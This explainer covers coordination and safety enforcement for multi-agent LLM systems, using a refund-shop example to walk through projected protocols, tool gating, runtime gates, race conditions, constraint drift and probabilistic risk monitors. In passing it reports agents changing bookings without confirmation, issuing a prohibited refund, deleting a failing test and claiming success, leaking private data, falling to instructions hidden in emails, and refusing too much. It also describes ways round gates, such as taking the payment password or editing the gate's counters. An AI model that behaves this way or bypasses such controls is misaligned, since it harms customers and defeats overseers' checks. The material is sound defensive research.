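Each pair of agents has a separate queue in each direction, and a program always receives from a named sender. This matters when agents work at the same time. In the main example, a planner sends a plan to a human reviewer and an executor, and both report to a fourth agent. The executor may finish before the reviewer has opened the plan. If the fourth agent took whichever message arrived first, it would receive the executor's result when it should have received the reviewer's critique. Its projected program instead leaves the result in the queue until the critique has arrived.

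The programs can't deadlock because the earliest unfinished step of the protocol can always proceed. The agents involved have done everything that comes before it, so it is next in their programs. If it is an action, its agent can perform it. If it is a message, the sender can send it because the queues have no size limit, and the receiver will find it at the front of the queue because it has already taken all the earlier messages.

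Bollig and colleagues prove that every partial run of the projected programs can be extended to a complete one. The hard part of the proof is handling two stages in sequence, because some agents may have begun the second stage while others are still in the first. They show that the first stage can always finish in a way that fits whatever the other agents have started. They checked all their results in Lean, a program that verifies proofs line by line.

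### What the proof leaves out

The proof assumes that every action finishes. If the checker's model call never returns, the checker never announces a decision, so the planner and the payer wait forever even though their programs match. Bollig and colleagues leave such calls, and the timeouts they require, to future work. The other agents still need a message after a timeout, so the shop could wrap the call in code that returns "no decision" after 60 seconds and add a branch to the protocol that refers such orders to a person.

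If the program around the model crashes, that code crashes with it. ZipperGen, the researchers' Python implementation, stores messages and results in a database so that a restarted workflow can continue from the saved state. Calls can also hang while waiting for a lock. The protocol doesn't show what happens inside an action, so projection wouldn't stop the two payers from deadlocking over the account and the ledger.

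The proof also assumes that every loop ends. If the shop wrote the photograph exchange into the protocol as a loop, no agent would get stuck, but the run could still last forever. To prevent this, one of ZipperGen's examples has two models compare medical diagnoses until they agree or reach a maximum number of rounds.

The theorem shows that a waiting agent could continue, but the scheduler still has to give it a turn. The theorem doesn't cover how the computer shares time among the programs.

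### Protocols that a model writes during the run

When nobody knows in advance what the workflow should be, ZipperGen lets a model write one during the run. The prompt lists the available agents and actions. By default the model may only arrange these in a sequence, but a developer can also allow conditionals and loops. Before the workflow runs, ordinary code checks that it follows the grammar, that the types match, and that each value is available to the agent that uses it. If a check fails, the model gets the error message and tries again. An accepted workflow goes through the same projection as a handwritten one, so it has the same guarantee against deadlock. Writing one workflow is much easier for a model than writing several programs whose messages match in every case.

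Bollig and colleagues tested this on a small arithmetic problem, which models had to split among three calculator agents. Each model had ten runs of up to eight attempts. GPT-4.1 passed the checks at the first attempt in all ten runs, but only six of its workflows gave the right answer. GPT-4.1 mini never passed at the first attempt, but it passed within eight attempts in every run, and nine of its workflows gave the right answer. GPT-4o mini and two small Qwen models never passed. The wrong answers came from a rule that any division by zero makes the whole result 0. Some workflows applied the rule only to the division and returned −10. The checks can't detect this, because a workflow's messages can match even when it computes the wrong thing.

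These are old models, and newer ones would probably write valid workflows more often. Li, Hou and Yoshida used session types to guide models in writing compatible variants of an existing protocol, and 95.6 to 99.5 percent of the results were valid (*Specification-Guided Synthesis of Deadlock-Free Communication Protocol Refinements with Large Language Models*, 2026).

### Offering only the tools that fit the current state

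*Concordat* enforces the protocol on the model at runtime. A developer writes an agent as a Python class and labels each tool with the state in which the agent may use it and the state that follows. The library builds the protocol from these labels. In its refund example, the agent starts with only one tool, which verifies the customer's identity. If this succeeds, the agent can propose a refund and ask for a decision, but only a person can approve or reject it.

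On every turn, the library gives the model only the tools that are legal in the current state. It allows one call at a time, so that each call starts from the state left by the previous one. If the model calls any other tool, the tool doesn't run and the model gets an error. In an early test, a model stopped relying on a result because the tool that had produced it was no longer on its list. The prompt now explains that tools appear step by step.

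The library checks the protocol when the developer defines the class. Every state must be reachable from the start and have a path to a final state. This rules out dead ends, but an agent could still keep repeating a cycle or stop calling tools. A second check covers classes that extend an existing agent. If a developer adds an "instant refund" tool that skips the identity check and the approval, the library rejects the new class and lists the skipped steps. This check explores every combination of states in the two protocols and always finishes because both are finite. The library has about 850 lines of code and 59 unit tests, but nobody has formally proved it correct.

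The experiment used 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. The airline's rules require an explicit "yes" before any change to a booking. The simulated customers pushed back the first time the agent asked for confirmation, for example with "just do it and stop asking". They said yes only if the agent asked again.

| Model | Agent | Tasks passed | Runs with an unconfirmed change |
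|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Standard | 112 of 128 | 29 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | *Concordat* | 105 of 128 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | Standard | 20 of 50 | 13 |
| GPT-4.1 | *Concordat* | 22 of 50 | 0 |

The zeros are expected, because the gate and the measurement both checked whether the customer's latest message contained "yes", "yep" or "yeah". That check would also accept "yes, but not that one". In the first Haiku test, the standard agent made an unconfirmed change in 13 tasks, and 8 of them still got full marks because the final booking was correct. With cooperative customers, the standard agent running on Haiku always waited for a yes.

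Neither difference in tasks passed is statistically significant. In most of the Haiku runs that only the standard agent passed, it made the change without getting a yes, while the *Concordat* agent gave up and transferred the customer to a person. The GPT-4.1 test added instructions to ask again but also changed the model, so the results can't show how much the instructions helped.

*Concordat* controls one agent's conversation, and projection from a multi-agent protocol is still a plan. The refund team could combine the two methods by using projected programs to pass the messages and giving the model inside each program a restricted list of tools.

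### Fixed protocols or free conversation

A protocol also blocks useful messages that its designer didn't foresee. Suppose the payer notices that another desk has already refunded an order. In a free conversation it could tell the checker, but its projected program only lets it pay and send a receipt. The designer can add an option at every step to stop and refer the order to a person, which handles many unforeseen cases but adds some work for people.

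Some evidence suggests that typed messages can make agents worse at working together. In *CypherMAS*, Kostromin, Sakhovskiy and Budennyy (2026) gave each agent an encrypted message and the key to another agent's message. Agents could talk only to their neighbours, so they had to pass requests and answers along a network. Compared with typed messages, free text raised the average success rate for most of the eleven models and lowered it for four. In a chain of 25 agents, Qwen3.8-27B succeeded 55 percent of the time with typed messages and 96 percent with free text. In a ring, Gemma4-31B did better with typed messages, succeeding 89 percent of the time against 77 percent with free text. Each figure is an average of only three runs.

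But the typed messages fixed only the format. The models still had to choose the recipient and remember whose request they were handling, and some models failed to act on many requests. The best route was known in advance, so projected programs could have done all the forwarding without a model. The experiment therefore gives reason to doubt that a strict format helps by itself, but it didn't test a fixed order of messages.

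A designer can also fix only the dependencies that matter. *Strabo* (Christie, Singh and Chopra, 2026) uses a language in which a protocol states what information each action needs, who may supply it and which actions exclude each other. Agents may act in any sequence that follows these rules, and software shows each agent the actions currently open to it. For the refund team, a payment would need the checker's approval of that customer order, and a rejection would exclude a payment. The agents could otherwise discuss the case in any sequence. This seems the best fit for the shop, because sequence matters most for payments, which the shop can't undo.

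*XFlow* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction for shared information. A model's output starts as a proposal, and the software adds it to the shared state only after checking its format and source and applying any approval rule.

All these methods assume that agents have a reason to take part. Gopinathan and colleagues point out that a buyer and a seller want different things, and that a protocol listing only their messages gives neither a reason to follow it. They still prefer formal protocols to agreements in ordinary language, which are ambiguous and hard to enforce. The lack of incentives matters less inside the refund team, where one shop runs all the agents, than it would if customers sent their own agents.

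Messages can also be false even when each has the right type, sender and place in the order. In ordinary distributed software, a message is either right or wrong, but *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that messages between language models can drift in meaning from one exchange to the next without an obvious error at any step. For example, a customer might write that a parcel "may have been damaged", the planner might pass this on as "damaged", and the checker might approve the refund because the damage is "confirmed".

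## Checking actions before they take effect

A payer can move money only by calling the payment tool, so a gate in front of that tool can keep the run's refunds within $1,000 even if every message that led to a payment was wrong.

### Why the model's output doesn't matter

Call the invariant I and the successive states of the run s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The argument has three premises:

1. I holds in the starting state s₀.
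2. Only the gate can change the protected state, which here is the total refunded.
3. The gate makes a change only if I holds in the resulting state.

It follows by induction that I holds in every state. It holds in s₀ by the first premise. Now suppose it holds in sₜ. If the next step leaves the protected state alone, I still holds in sₜ₊₁. If the next step changes the protected state, the gate must have made the change, so I holds in sₜ₊₁ by the third premise.

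This proof makes no assumptions about what the models output. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) makes this explicit by collecting everything unpredictable about a run into one sequence, ω: the models' replies, the tool results, the clock readings and the order in which the agents take turns. The run is deterministic for a given ω, and the theorem holds for every ω, so it covers confused models, manipulated models and unlucky timing.

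In Sterling's design, Agentic Redux, agents can only propose changes. A central program works out the state that a proposal would produce and tests it against a list of invariants. It then accepts the proposal, rejects it or refers it to a person, and logs the decision. Because the program tests the resulting state and not just the request, a bug in the code that computes the new state can't let a violation through.

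### Where the argument can fail

The second premise is that the gate covers every route to the protected state. If an agent has a command line and can find the payment service's password, it can pay without using the payment tool, so only the gate should hold the password. *Atomix* (2026), a system that controls when the effects of tool calls become permanent, works with unmodified tools, but only if every call passes through its adapters. Human approval is also a route to the protected state. Sterling lets a person approve a change that breaks an invariant, so its guarantee holds only if no one approves such a change.

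The rule also has to be the one the shop wants. If the shop meant to limit refunds to $1,000 a day but the code applies that limit to each run, ten runs in one day could pay out $10,000, and the gate would correctly report no violations.

The gate's record has to match the world as well. If the gate counts a refund of €80 as $80, the recorded total can stay within the limit after the real one has passed it. A record can also be out of date. Sterling gives an example from medical billing in Arizona, where the number of laboratory drug tests that the public insurer covers depends on how long ago the patient last tested positive. A patient with more than 90 clean days may have three such tests in 90 days. On March 23 the patient has one, which is negative. On March 26 a cheaper screening test detects opioids, and the clinic orders a second laboratory test. The positive screening moves the patient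 into a group that may have only one laboratory test in seven days, so the insurer would not cover the second. A billing agent that still has the old status would treat it as covered.

The agents must not be able to alter the gate, so it should run as a separate program, and the agents should have no permission to write to its code, rules or counters. An agent that could edit the running total could lower it so that any refund would fit under the limit.

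### Two payments at once

A correct rule and an accurate record aren't enough if the record can change between the check and the payment. Suppose the run has already refunded $900, and each payer has its own gate and an approved $80 refund to make.

| Moment | Payer A's gate | Payer B's gate | Total refunded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads $900 | | $900 |
| 2 | | Reads $900 | $900 |
| 3 | Allows $80, since 980 ≤ 1,000 | Allows $80, since 980 ≤ 1,000 | $900 |
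| 4 | Pays | | $980 |
| 5 | | Pays | $1,060 |

Each decision was right for the total the gate had read. The third premise fails because payer B's gate applied its change to a state it had never checked.

*S-Bus* (2026) defines one form of this race precisely enough for a program to find it in a log: two agents read the same version of a record, then both write to it, the second without rereading it. Software can prevent this by refusing any write based on an old version. But if each payer wrote its refunds to a separate record, the writes would not conflict, and the total would still exceed the limit. Database researchers call this write skew. Sterling's example is a $100,000 budget from which one agent spends $45,000 while another spends $60,000.

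As with a shared token budget, the repair is a reservation, which here needs one gate for both payers. Let p be the amount paid and r the amount reserved for payments still under way. For a payment of v dollars, the gate performs this as a single operation that nothing can interrupt:

if p + r + v ≤ 1,000, add v to r; otherwise refuse

For payer A, 900 + 0 + 80 = 980, so the gate reserves $80. For payer B, 900 + 80 + 80 = 1,060, so the gate refuses the payment. When a payment succeeds, the gate moves the amount v from the reserved total r to the paid total p. When a payment definitely fails, the gate subtracts v from r. If the outcome is unknown, the gate keeps the reservation.

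The induction now works with a slightly stronger invariant, p + r ≤ 1,000. The gate checks this invariant before every reservation. A successful payment leaves the sum p + r unchanged, and a failed one lowers it. Since r is never negative, p can't exceed $1,000.

A reservation can block a payment unnecessarily. If payer A's payment fails, the budget had room for payer B's $80 after all. The gate should distinguish "the budget is spent" from "another payment is holding the budget", so that payer B can decide whether to try again. Large reservations make this more common. In Khan's test with a locked counter, each of three agents needed to reserve 31 units from a budget of 60, so only one reservation fit at a time.

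*CoAgent* (2026) describes serializability as the ideal for concurrent agents, meaning that the result is always one the agents could have produced by running one after another in some order. No such order produces the total of $1,060, because the second payer would have read $980. Classical databases achieve serializability by controlling how transactions read and write plain data, which the database can hold back or overwrite. This works poorly for agents, because an agent may run for hours and nobody can overwrite a payment. The shared gate is a smaller remedy that makes agents take turns only for the check and the reservation, so they can still read, plan and write messages at the same time.

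### Which rules need a shared gate

Sterling first lists the pieces of state that each rule refers to. If they all belong to one agent, that agent can enforce the rule locally. A rule that refers to the state of two or more agents goes to the central program.

Whether a rule needs coordination depends on who can change the things it refers to. It isn't enough for one agent to see them all, since both payers could see the running total. A second test of Sterling's covers this case by saying that a rule needs coordination if two actions can each be acceptable alone but break it together.

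| Rule | Who can change what it depends on | Gate |
|---|---|---|
| No single refund exceeds $500 | Only the payer making the call | The payer's own |
| No payment comes before approval | The checker | The payer's own, if approvals are final |
| No order is paid twice | Both payers | Shared |
| Refunds total at most $1,000 | Both payers | Shared |

The approval rule works with a separate gate because an approval is final. If the approval reaches the payer's gate late, the payment is delayed but still correct. If the checker could withdraw an approval, the withdrawal might arrive just after the gate had checked the approval, so this rule would need a shared gate too.

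A designer can sometimes turn a shared rule into a separate rule for each agent. If the planner assigns each order to one payer, that payer's gate can prevent double payment. The shop could also split the remaining $100 into $50 for each payer, which would keep their total refunds within the limit regardless of timing. But then neither payer could make its $80 refund, whereas the shared gate would have allowed one of the two.

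The refund gate has to check both the approval and the total, because a payment can fit within the budget without being approved. In *Agent libOS*, likewise, the budget check limits how much permitted work may run but doesn't authorize any of it.

### Triggers, conditions and responses

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, provide a small language for writing a gate's rules. Each rule names an event, some conditions and a response. The shop could write its limit as follows:

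- **Trigger:** an agent is about to call the payment tool.
- **Condition:** the payment would take the total above $1,000.
- **Response:** stop.

A rule's conditions are Python functions that examine the user's request and the run so far, and the response follows only if all of them return true. A change in the environment or the end of the task can also trigger a rule. A rule can stop the agent, ask the user, carry out a preset action or have the model reconsider. In one example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob, and a rule requires confirmation unless Bob is a family member. Asking the model to reconsider guarantees nothing unless the gate also checks the model's next action.

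Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on agents that write code, control a simulated household robot and drive a car. The coding agent received 750 risky requests and tried to run a program for 422 of them, but 58 of these programs lacked the requested flaw. AgentSpec's rules flagged 333 of the other 364, or 91 percent. Of the 31 they missed, 22 leaked information through side effects such as timing. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and let 58 run because they were harmless.

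The robot completed no hazardous tasks with the rules in place. Without them, it completed up to 79 percent, depending on the type of hazard. Its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6 to 54.3 percent with the rules. The car obeyed the traffic laws in all eight driving scenarios. Evaluating the conditions took less than 3 milliseconds on average, while the coding tasks took 25.4 seconds and the robot tasks took 9.8 seconds.

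These tests mostly compare an agent that has rules with the same agent without them. The researchers wrote the coding rules from the benchmark's descriptions of the risks. The results therefore show that the language can express such rules, but provide less evidence about risks that nobody described in advance.

### Checking the order of actions with a solver

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, present Agent-C, which specializes in rules about the order of tool calls. Its language has expressions such as Before and After, and its rules can refer to arguments, earlier results and the current contents of a database. The refund team's approval rule would say that before any payment, the checker must have approved the same order for the same amount. Agent-C translates such a rule into first-order logic, roughly like this:

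∀t: pay(o, v) at step t ⇒ ∃t′ < t: approve(o, v) at step t′

Here o is the order and v the amount. Agent-C also translates the run so far into logical facts and adds the proposed call. It gives everything to Z3, a program that checks whether a set of logical statements can all be true together. The call may proceed only if they can, meaning the run could still continue in a way that obeys the rules.

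Suppose the trace contains an approval of $420 for order 1 but none for order 2. A payment of $420 for order 1 fits the formula. Agent-C refuses a payment of $310 for order 2 because the formula requires an earlier approval, which no later step can supply.

When Agent-C has access to the model's token probabilities, it intervenes while the model is writing a tool call. The model writes the tool's name first, then its arguments. If an argument has the wrong type, Agent-C discards only that argument and has the model write another. Once the call is complete, Z3 checks it against the rules. If the call fails, Agent-C has the model start again from the tool name. Providers of closed models don't expose these probabilities, so for those models Agent-C checks the finished call and prompts the model again if it fails. After a fixed number of failures, Agent-C records an error, which appears in the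 next prompt.

Kamath and colleagues prove that if a run has obeyed the rules so far, it will still obey them after any call that Agent-C allows. This is the same induction as before, with the same premises. One premise is that no other process changes the tools' data. Two payers with separate copies of Agent-C would break it, and could both pass the budget check and pay $1,060. The guarantee is also weaker for actions required later. If the model ends a session before doing something that an After rule requires, Agent-C can only mark the ending as an error.

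The main test used 115 ordinary retail tasks from τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark, and 17 hostile ones that the researchers added. The table gives the rounded retail results. DynaGuard is a language model that judges whether each action follows a written policy.

| Agent | Protection | Runs that obeyed the rules | Tasks completed within the rules | Hostile tasks that caused harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
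| Qwen3-32B | None | 38% | 26% | 14% |
| Qwen3-32B | DynaGuard | 77% | 10% | 20% |
| Qwen3-32B | AgentSpec | 84% | 37% | 2% |
| Qwen3-32B | Agent-C | 100% | 53% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | None | 93% | 77% | 29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Agent-C | 100% | 80% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | None | 92% | 71% | 4% |
| GPT-5 | Agent-C | 100% | 74% | 0% |

In one adversarial task, a customer who had paid by credit card asked for a refund to PayPal. The prompt prohibited this, but Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, tried to issue the refund. With Agent-C, the agent refused and passed the case to a person.

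The comparison with AgentSpec is less clear than it looks in the table. Kamath and colleagues wrote the AgentSpec rules themselves, and since AgentSpec's conditions are ordinary Python functions, better rules might have improved its results. With Qwen3-32B, AgentSpec also completed slightly more of the airline tasks than Agent-C, 39 percent against 36, although it obeyed the rules in only 79 percent of runs.

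Agent-C slowed Qwen3-32B to an average of 480 seconds per task across the ordinary retail and airline tasks, compared with 333 without protection, 409 with AgentSpec and 494 with DynaGuard. Intervening while the agent writes a call uses fewer tokens and raises task success compared with prompting again after a failed call, but the agent's safety doesn't depend on it. With the smaller Qwen3-8B, obedience was 100 percent with either method, while prompting again lowered retail success from 42 to 37 percent and raised the average output per call to the agent from 359 to 600 tokens.

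### Following the rules without a solver

ContrAgent, the contract system from Xiao and colleagues, needs less computation. For each temporal rule, it stores only what the rest of the run must satisfy and updates this after every event, so the computation per check doesn't grow with the length of the trace. On SOPBench, the benchmark of written procedures, ContrAgent added 0.135 seconds to a typical task of 1.96 seconds. Putting the procedures in the prompt added 0.905 seconds, and using a second model as a judge added 1.34 seconds.

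Agent-C increased the number of completed tasks, while ContrAgent left it almost unchanged. Much of this difference may come from the scoring. Kamath and colleagues count a task as completed only if the agent also obeyed the rules, so preventing a violation can turn a failure into a success. Xiao and colleagues score permitted and prohibited tasks separately.

The exact contracts also held up with a weaker agent. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the prompt alone blocked 45 percent of prohibited tasks, down from 94 percent, while ContrAgent still blocked 98 percent. ContrAgent's success on permitted tasks fell from 90 to 68 percent, since a gate can't make up for an agent's failure to choose the right actions. Prompts also worked poorly for long procedures. On permitted tasks with ten or more constraints, agents with the procedures in their prompts succeeded 18 percent of the time because they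 refused too much, while agents with ContrAgent always succeeded.

### How a rule gets lost between agents

A team of agents can lose a limit even if the first prompt stated it clearly. Suppose the shop tells the planner to refund three orders and stay within $1,000 in total. The planner might write a summary that mentions only the orders, or it might pass the limit on and each payer might treat the $1,000 as its own allowance.

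In *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) use the term "constraint drift" for when a rule no longer governs the actions it was meant for, even if it still appears in the prompt or the final report. Their examples come from coding agents. A summary turns a ban on deleting files outside one module into an instruction to clean up irrelevant files. An agent with permission to read a file delegates the work, and the next agent takes this as permission to edit the file. A password is passed along in an internal message, which a check on the final answer would miss. A log records a deletion but not who authorized it. An agent under pressure to succeed deletes a failing test and reports success.

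Repeating the rule in every prompt helps, but each copy is more text that an agent can shorten, misread or keep after the rule has changed. Li and colleagues would store each important rule as a signed record with a version number, a scope, an expiry date and a test that software can run. Before a critical action, the gate checks that:

- the proposal refers to the current version of the rules;
- the agent's delegated permission covers the action;
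- any sensitive data may go where the action would send it;
- the test for every active rule passes;
- the agent has supplied the required evidence.

The gate then logs its decision in a chain of fingerprints, so later changes to the log can be detected. If the shop lowers its limit to $900 during a run, a payer whose context still contains the old limit will refer to an old version of the rules, so the gate will refuse the payment.

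The agents still need the rule in their prompts, because a gate can only block actions. A planner without the limit can't decide which customer should get the last $100. The orchestrator can copy the current limit and balance from the gate into each prompt, so no agent depends on another to pass them on.

Li and colleagues measured how much a check on the final answer misses by replaying 4,979 recorded runs from AgentLeak, a collection of multi-agent tasks with private data. The table gives the share of runs in which agents exposed data they should have protected.

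| Where the check ran | Final answer | Messages between agents | Shared memory | Anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 27.2% | 68.8% | 46.7% | 68.9% |
| Final answer only | 2.9% | 68.8% | 46.7% | 68.8% |
| All three places | 2.9% | 3.3% | 2.7% | 5.7% |

Checking only the final answer made the system look safe while the internal leaks continued. But a replay can't show how agents would have reacted to the missing data, or whether they had lost the rule or just ignored it, and this one didn't test delegation. On runs held back for testing, the strictest version of the check exposed no prohibited data but also removed all the permitted information from the final answers. A better-tuned version kept all the permitted information and exposed prohibited data in only 1.7 percent of runs.

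### Missing rules and bad translations

A gate cannot stop a violation that no rule describes. When Xiao and colleagues applied their SOPBench contracts to 5,435 recorded runs that had broken the procedures, the contracts caught only 75 percent. Correcting the most influential input to the checks raised this by 0.3 percentage points, so Xiao and colleagues attribute the gap to missing rules rather than misread events. The 75 percent is hard to reconcile with the 98 percent in the live test, though the recorded violations may have been subtler.

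Sterling suggests looking for gaps in the rules by following one case from start to finish and checking at each change whether the rules would block every invalid move. Suppose the refund team's checker approves an order, then rejects it after receiving new evidence. A rule that only requires an earlier approval would still allow the payment. Rules can also contradict each other. If one prohibits payment before the customer's confirmation and another prohibits confirmation before payment, no refund can go through. ContrAgent tests whether all its contracts can hold at the same time and reports the smallest groups of contracts that conflict.

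Translating rules from prose introduces further mistakes. Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model, write AgentSpec rules. For the household robot, 96 percent of the actions these rules blocked were hazardous, but the rules missed 29 percent of the hazards. One rule, meant to prevent damage from spilled liquids, banned all pouring, so the robot couldn't water a plant. A rule for driving in fog applied the speed limit only in the fast lane. For the coding agent, some rules protected only the files named in the examples.

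Kamath and colleagues got better results with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its translation of the retail policy into Agent-C's language produced the same compliance and success rates as the handwritten rules when Qwen3-8B was the agent. The retail policy was already quite precise, which probably made translation easier. But even a precise language can be misread. In Agent-C, Before(pay, approve) means that approval must come before payment. Someone who reads the order the other way might write Before(approve, pay), which allows payments without approval and blocks approvals until there has been a payment.

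A developer can catch many such errors by testing each rule on an action it should block, such as pouring water on a laptop, and a similar one it should allow, such as pouring water on a plant. Xiao and colleagues also have each formula translated back into ordinary language for a person to review.

### What happens after a refusal

A blocked agent may propose the same action again. Agent-C limits the attempts within one step, but the model can try again at the next step, so the run still needs its overall cap. The gate's reply can help the agent avoid repeating the action. ContrAgent names the rule that blocked it and, where possible, what the agent should do first, such as checking the refund policy. If the agent repeats a refused call and nothing relevant has changed, the gate will refuse it again, so the orchestrator can refer the case to a person without waiting for the cap.

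Other agents give up too easily. In the healthcare part of SOPBench, success on permitted tasks fell from 90 to 83 percent with ContrAgent because the agent didn't try again after a refusal, even though it was free to.

The state may also change while the system waits for a person to decide. Sterling's proof assumes that all other activity stops during the wait. A refund shop would probably prefer to let other orders continue and have the gate repeat its checks after the person approves.

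### Harm through permitted actions

Some harmful runs break no rule that the gate can check. Xiao and colleagues studied this with AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in emails and other material that an agent reads. Their contracts blocked calls such as sending an email if the recipient came from that material, unless the user had named the recipient or the recipient was otherwise legitimate for the task. In recorded runs from 22 models, this reduced the rate of successful attacks from 18.0 to 5.3 percent.

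Of the attacks that the contracts missed, 82 percent involved no malicious tool call. Some only distracted the agent from its task, and others worked through the text of its reply. In the remaining 18 percent, the agent made a harmful call using only legitimate values. The refund team has the same weakness. If a deceptive photograph leads the checker to approve a refund for a real order, the payment matches the approval and fits the budget, so the gate allows it.

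## Predicting violations and recovering from them

A gate can't enforce a rule that can be broken just by time passing. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The robot puts water on to boil, then goes to fetch a package from the porch. The rule permits both actions, so something has to send the robot back before the ten minutes are up.

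Blocking can also be too strict. Suppose the refund shop wants the order page that customers see to agree with its payment records. A payer issues a refund in one step and updates the page in the next, so the page and the records disagree between the two steps. A gate that required agreement after every step would block every refund. The shop would do better to allow the disagreement but require the page to match the records within a few steps.

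### Hard and soft constraints

A run must never break a hard constraint, but it may briefly break a soft one if something repairs the breach in time. The $1,000 limit should be hard because the shop can't count on getting the money back. The rule about the order page can be soft because an outdated page does little harm and is easy to correct. A rule against revealing a customer's address should be hard because the disclosure can't be undone.

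*AgentLTL* (2026), a system for checking tool calls, has four levels of severity for violations. At the highest level, it blocks the call and stops the run. At the second, it blocks the call but stops the run only after repeated attempts. At the third, it always blocks the call and gives a warning. At the lowest, it lets the call through and logs it.

Repairs also need to happen in a set order. The software in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) first retries a failed action if the error looks temporary, then asks the model for an alternative. If neither works, it compensates for each completed action by taking another action to offset it, starting with the actions that depend on others. After a mistaken refund, the shop would correct the confirmation email first and then ask for the money back.

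The customer may refuse. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that compensation can itself fail, and describes a study of five agent frameworks in which returning to a saved state led to a double payment. Restoring the state takes the agent's memory back to before the payment but does not reverse the payment itself.

### Estimating risk from earlier runs

ProbGuard, first called Pro2Guard, tries to warn before a violation happens. It works in four stages:

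1. An expert defines the unsafe state and a few yes/no tests, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. The answers at any moment form an abstract state.
2. Software turns recorded runs into sequences of abstract states and counts how often each state follows each other state.
3. The counts become probabilities. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one.
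4. During a new run, a program computes the chance of staying safe from the current state. If this is below a threshold θ, the monitor stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

A higher θ makes the monitor stricter.

Suppose the refund team's shop promises an answer within 20 minutes and classes a run as on time, behind schedule or past the deadline. In its recordings, 100 steps began on time, and the team was still on time after 90 and behind after 10. Another 20 steps began behind schedule. The team caught up in 10 of these, stayed behind in 6 and missed the deadline in 4.

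| Current state | Next: on time | Next: behind | Next: past deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| On time | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Behind | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Past deadline | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Let sₙ be the chance of missing the deadline within n steps for a team that is on time, and bₙ the same chance for a team that is behind. Both are 0 for n = 0, and then

sₙ₊₁ = 0.9sₙ + 0.1bₙ

bₙ₊₁ = 0.5sₙ + 0.3bₙ + 0.2

A team that is on time has a 0 chance of a violation within one step, 0.02 within two and about 0.09 within five. For a team that is behind, the chances are 0.2, 0.26 and about 0.33. The chance of staying safe for five steps is therefore about 0.91 for a team that is on time and 0.67 for one that is behind. With θ = 0.7, the monitor intervenes as soon as the team falls behind, perhaps by passing an order to a person. With θ = 0.5, it never intervenes before the deadline has passed, and with θ = 0.95,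 it interrupts every run at the first step.

Rare transitions may be missing from the recordings. For the household robot, Wang and colleagues add one imaginary observation of every physically possible transition, so none gets a probability of zero. In the refund example, this would raise the estimated chance of missing the deadline from 4/20 to 5/23.

### How early the warnings came

Wang and colleagues first tested ProbGuard on Apollo, a self-driving system that combines neural networks with handwritten code and contains no language model. They learned each chain from 30 recorded runs. In seven scenarios, they measured how long before a collision or traffic violation ProbGuard gave its first warning. They also counted false alarms on runs that stayed safe.

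| Threshold θ | Average warning time, by scenario | Safe runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.01 to 15.84 seconds | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.01 to 23.02 seconds | 75% |
| 0.7 | 0.77 to 38.66 seconds | 100% |

The monitor gave its longest warning, 38.66 seconds, only at a threshold where it also flagged every safe run. At θ = 0.3, it raised no false alarms. It warned more than six seconds ahead in four scenarios and less than a second ahead in the other three. The shortest warning, 0.01 seconds, was useless because a single check takes about 0.1 seconds.

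The second test used a simulated household robot running on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

| Response to a predicted risk | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 41% | 59% |
| Stop, θ = 0.3 | 29% | 49% |
| Stop, θ = 0.5 | 21% | 41% |
| Stop, θ = 0.7 | 5% | 20% |
| Stop, θ = 0.9 | 3% | 10% |
| Warn the agent, θ = 0.9 | 14% | 48% |

The strictest setting made the robot safe mainly by preventing it from completing tasks, since at least 87 percent of those runs did no harm but completed nothing. Warning the agent preserved most of the task completions, but one run in seven was still unsafe.

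ProbGuard also has a statistical guarantee. With enough recorded runs, the computed chance of staying safe, P̂, is probably close to the true chance, P:

Pr(|P̂ − P| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

Wang and colleagues calculate that an error ε of 0.1 with 95 percent confidence (δ = 0.05) requires 185 to 1,016 runs for the driving models and 530 to about 100,000 for the household models. They used 30 runs, so the guarantee covers none of the results above. An error of 0.1 is also large enough to change whether the monitor intervenes. In their stove example, the monitor computes a 0.86 chance of staying safe and intervenes because this is below the threshold θ of 0.9, but the true chance could be 0.96.

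More recordings wouldn't fix a poor choice of abstract states. If the robot behaves differently after a failed attempt and no test records the failure, the next state depends on something the chain can't represent. The guarantee covers errors from limited data but not this kind of error.

### When the tasks or the model change

ProbGuard doesn't update its chain during operation. Suppose the refund shop switches to a slower model that falls behind in 30 percent of on-time steps instead of 10 percent. For a team that is on time, the chance of missing the deadline within five steps rises from 9 to 23 percent, but the monitor still computes 9 percent.

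The type of task can matter even more. In *SafetyDrift*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) fitted Markov chains to 357 Claude Sonnet runs in which an agent might read private data and then send it out. From a state of mild risk, the chance of a violation within five steps was 85 percent in communication tasks and below 5 percent in debugging and system administration. They therefore fitted a separate chain for each task type. The resulting monitor caught 36 of 38 violations, an average of 3.7 steps ahead, and raised false alarms on 4 of 34 safe runs.

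The type of task alone predicts violations almost as well as the chains do. Every communication run and 80 percent of data-handling runs ended in a violation, compared with 3 or 4 percent of runs of the other types. A monitor that flagged every communication and data-handling run would have caught 97 percent of the violations in the full set of recordings, with false alarms on 12 percent of safe runs. The result is therefore weak evidence that the chains can distinguish dangerous runs from safe ones of the same type. The labels are also crude, because the software could count an email as a leak even if the agent had removed the private details.

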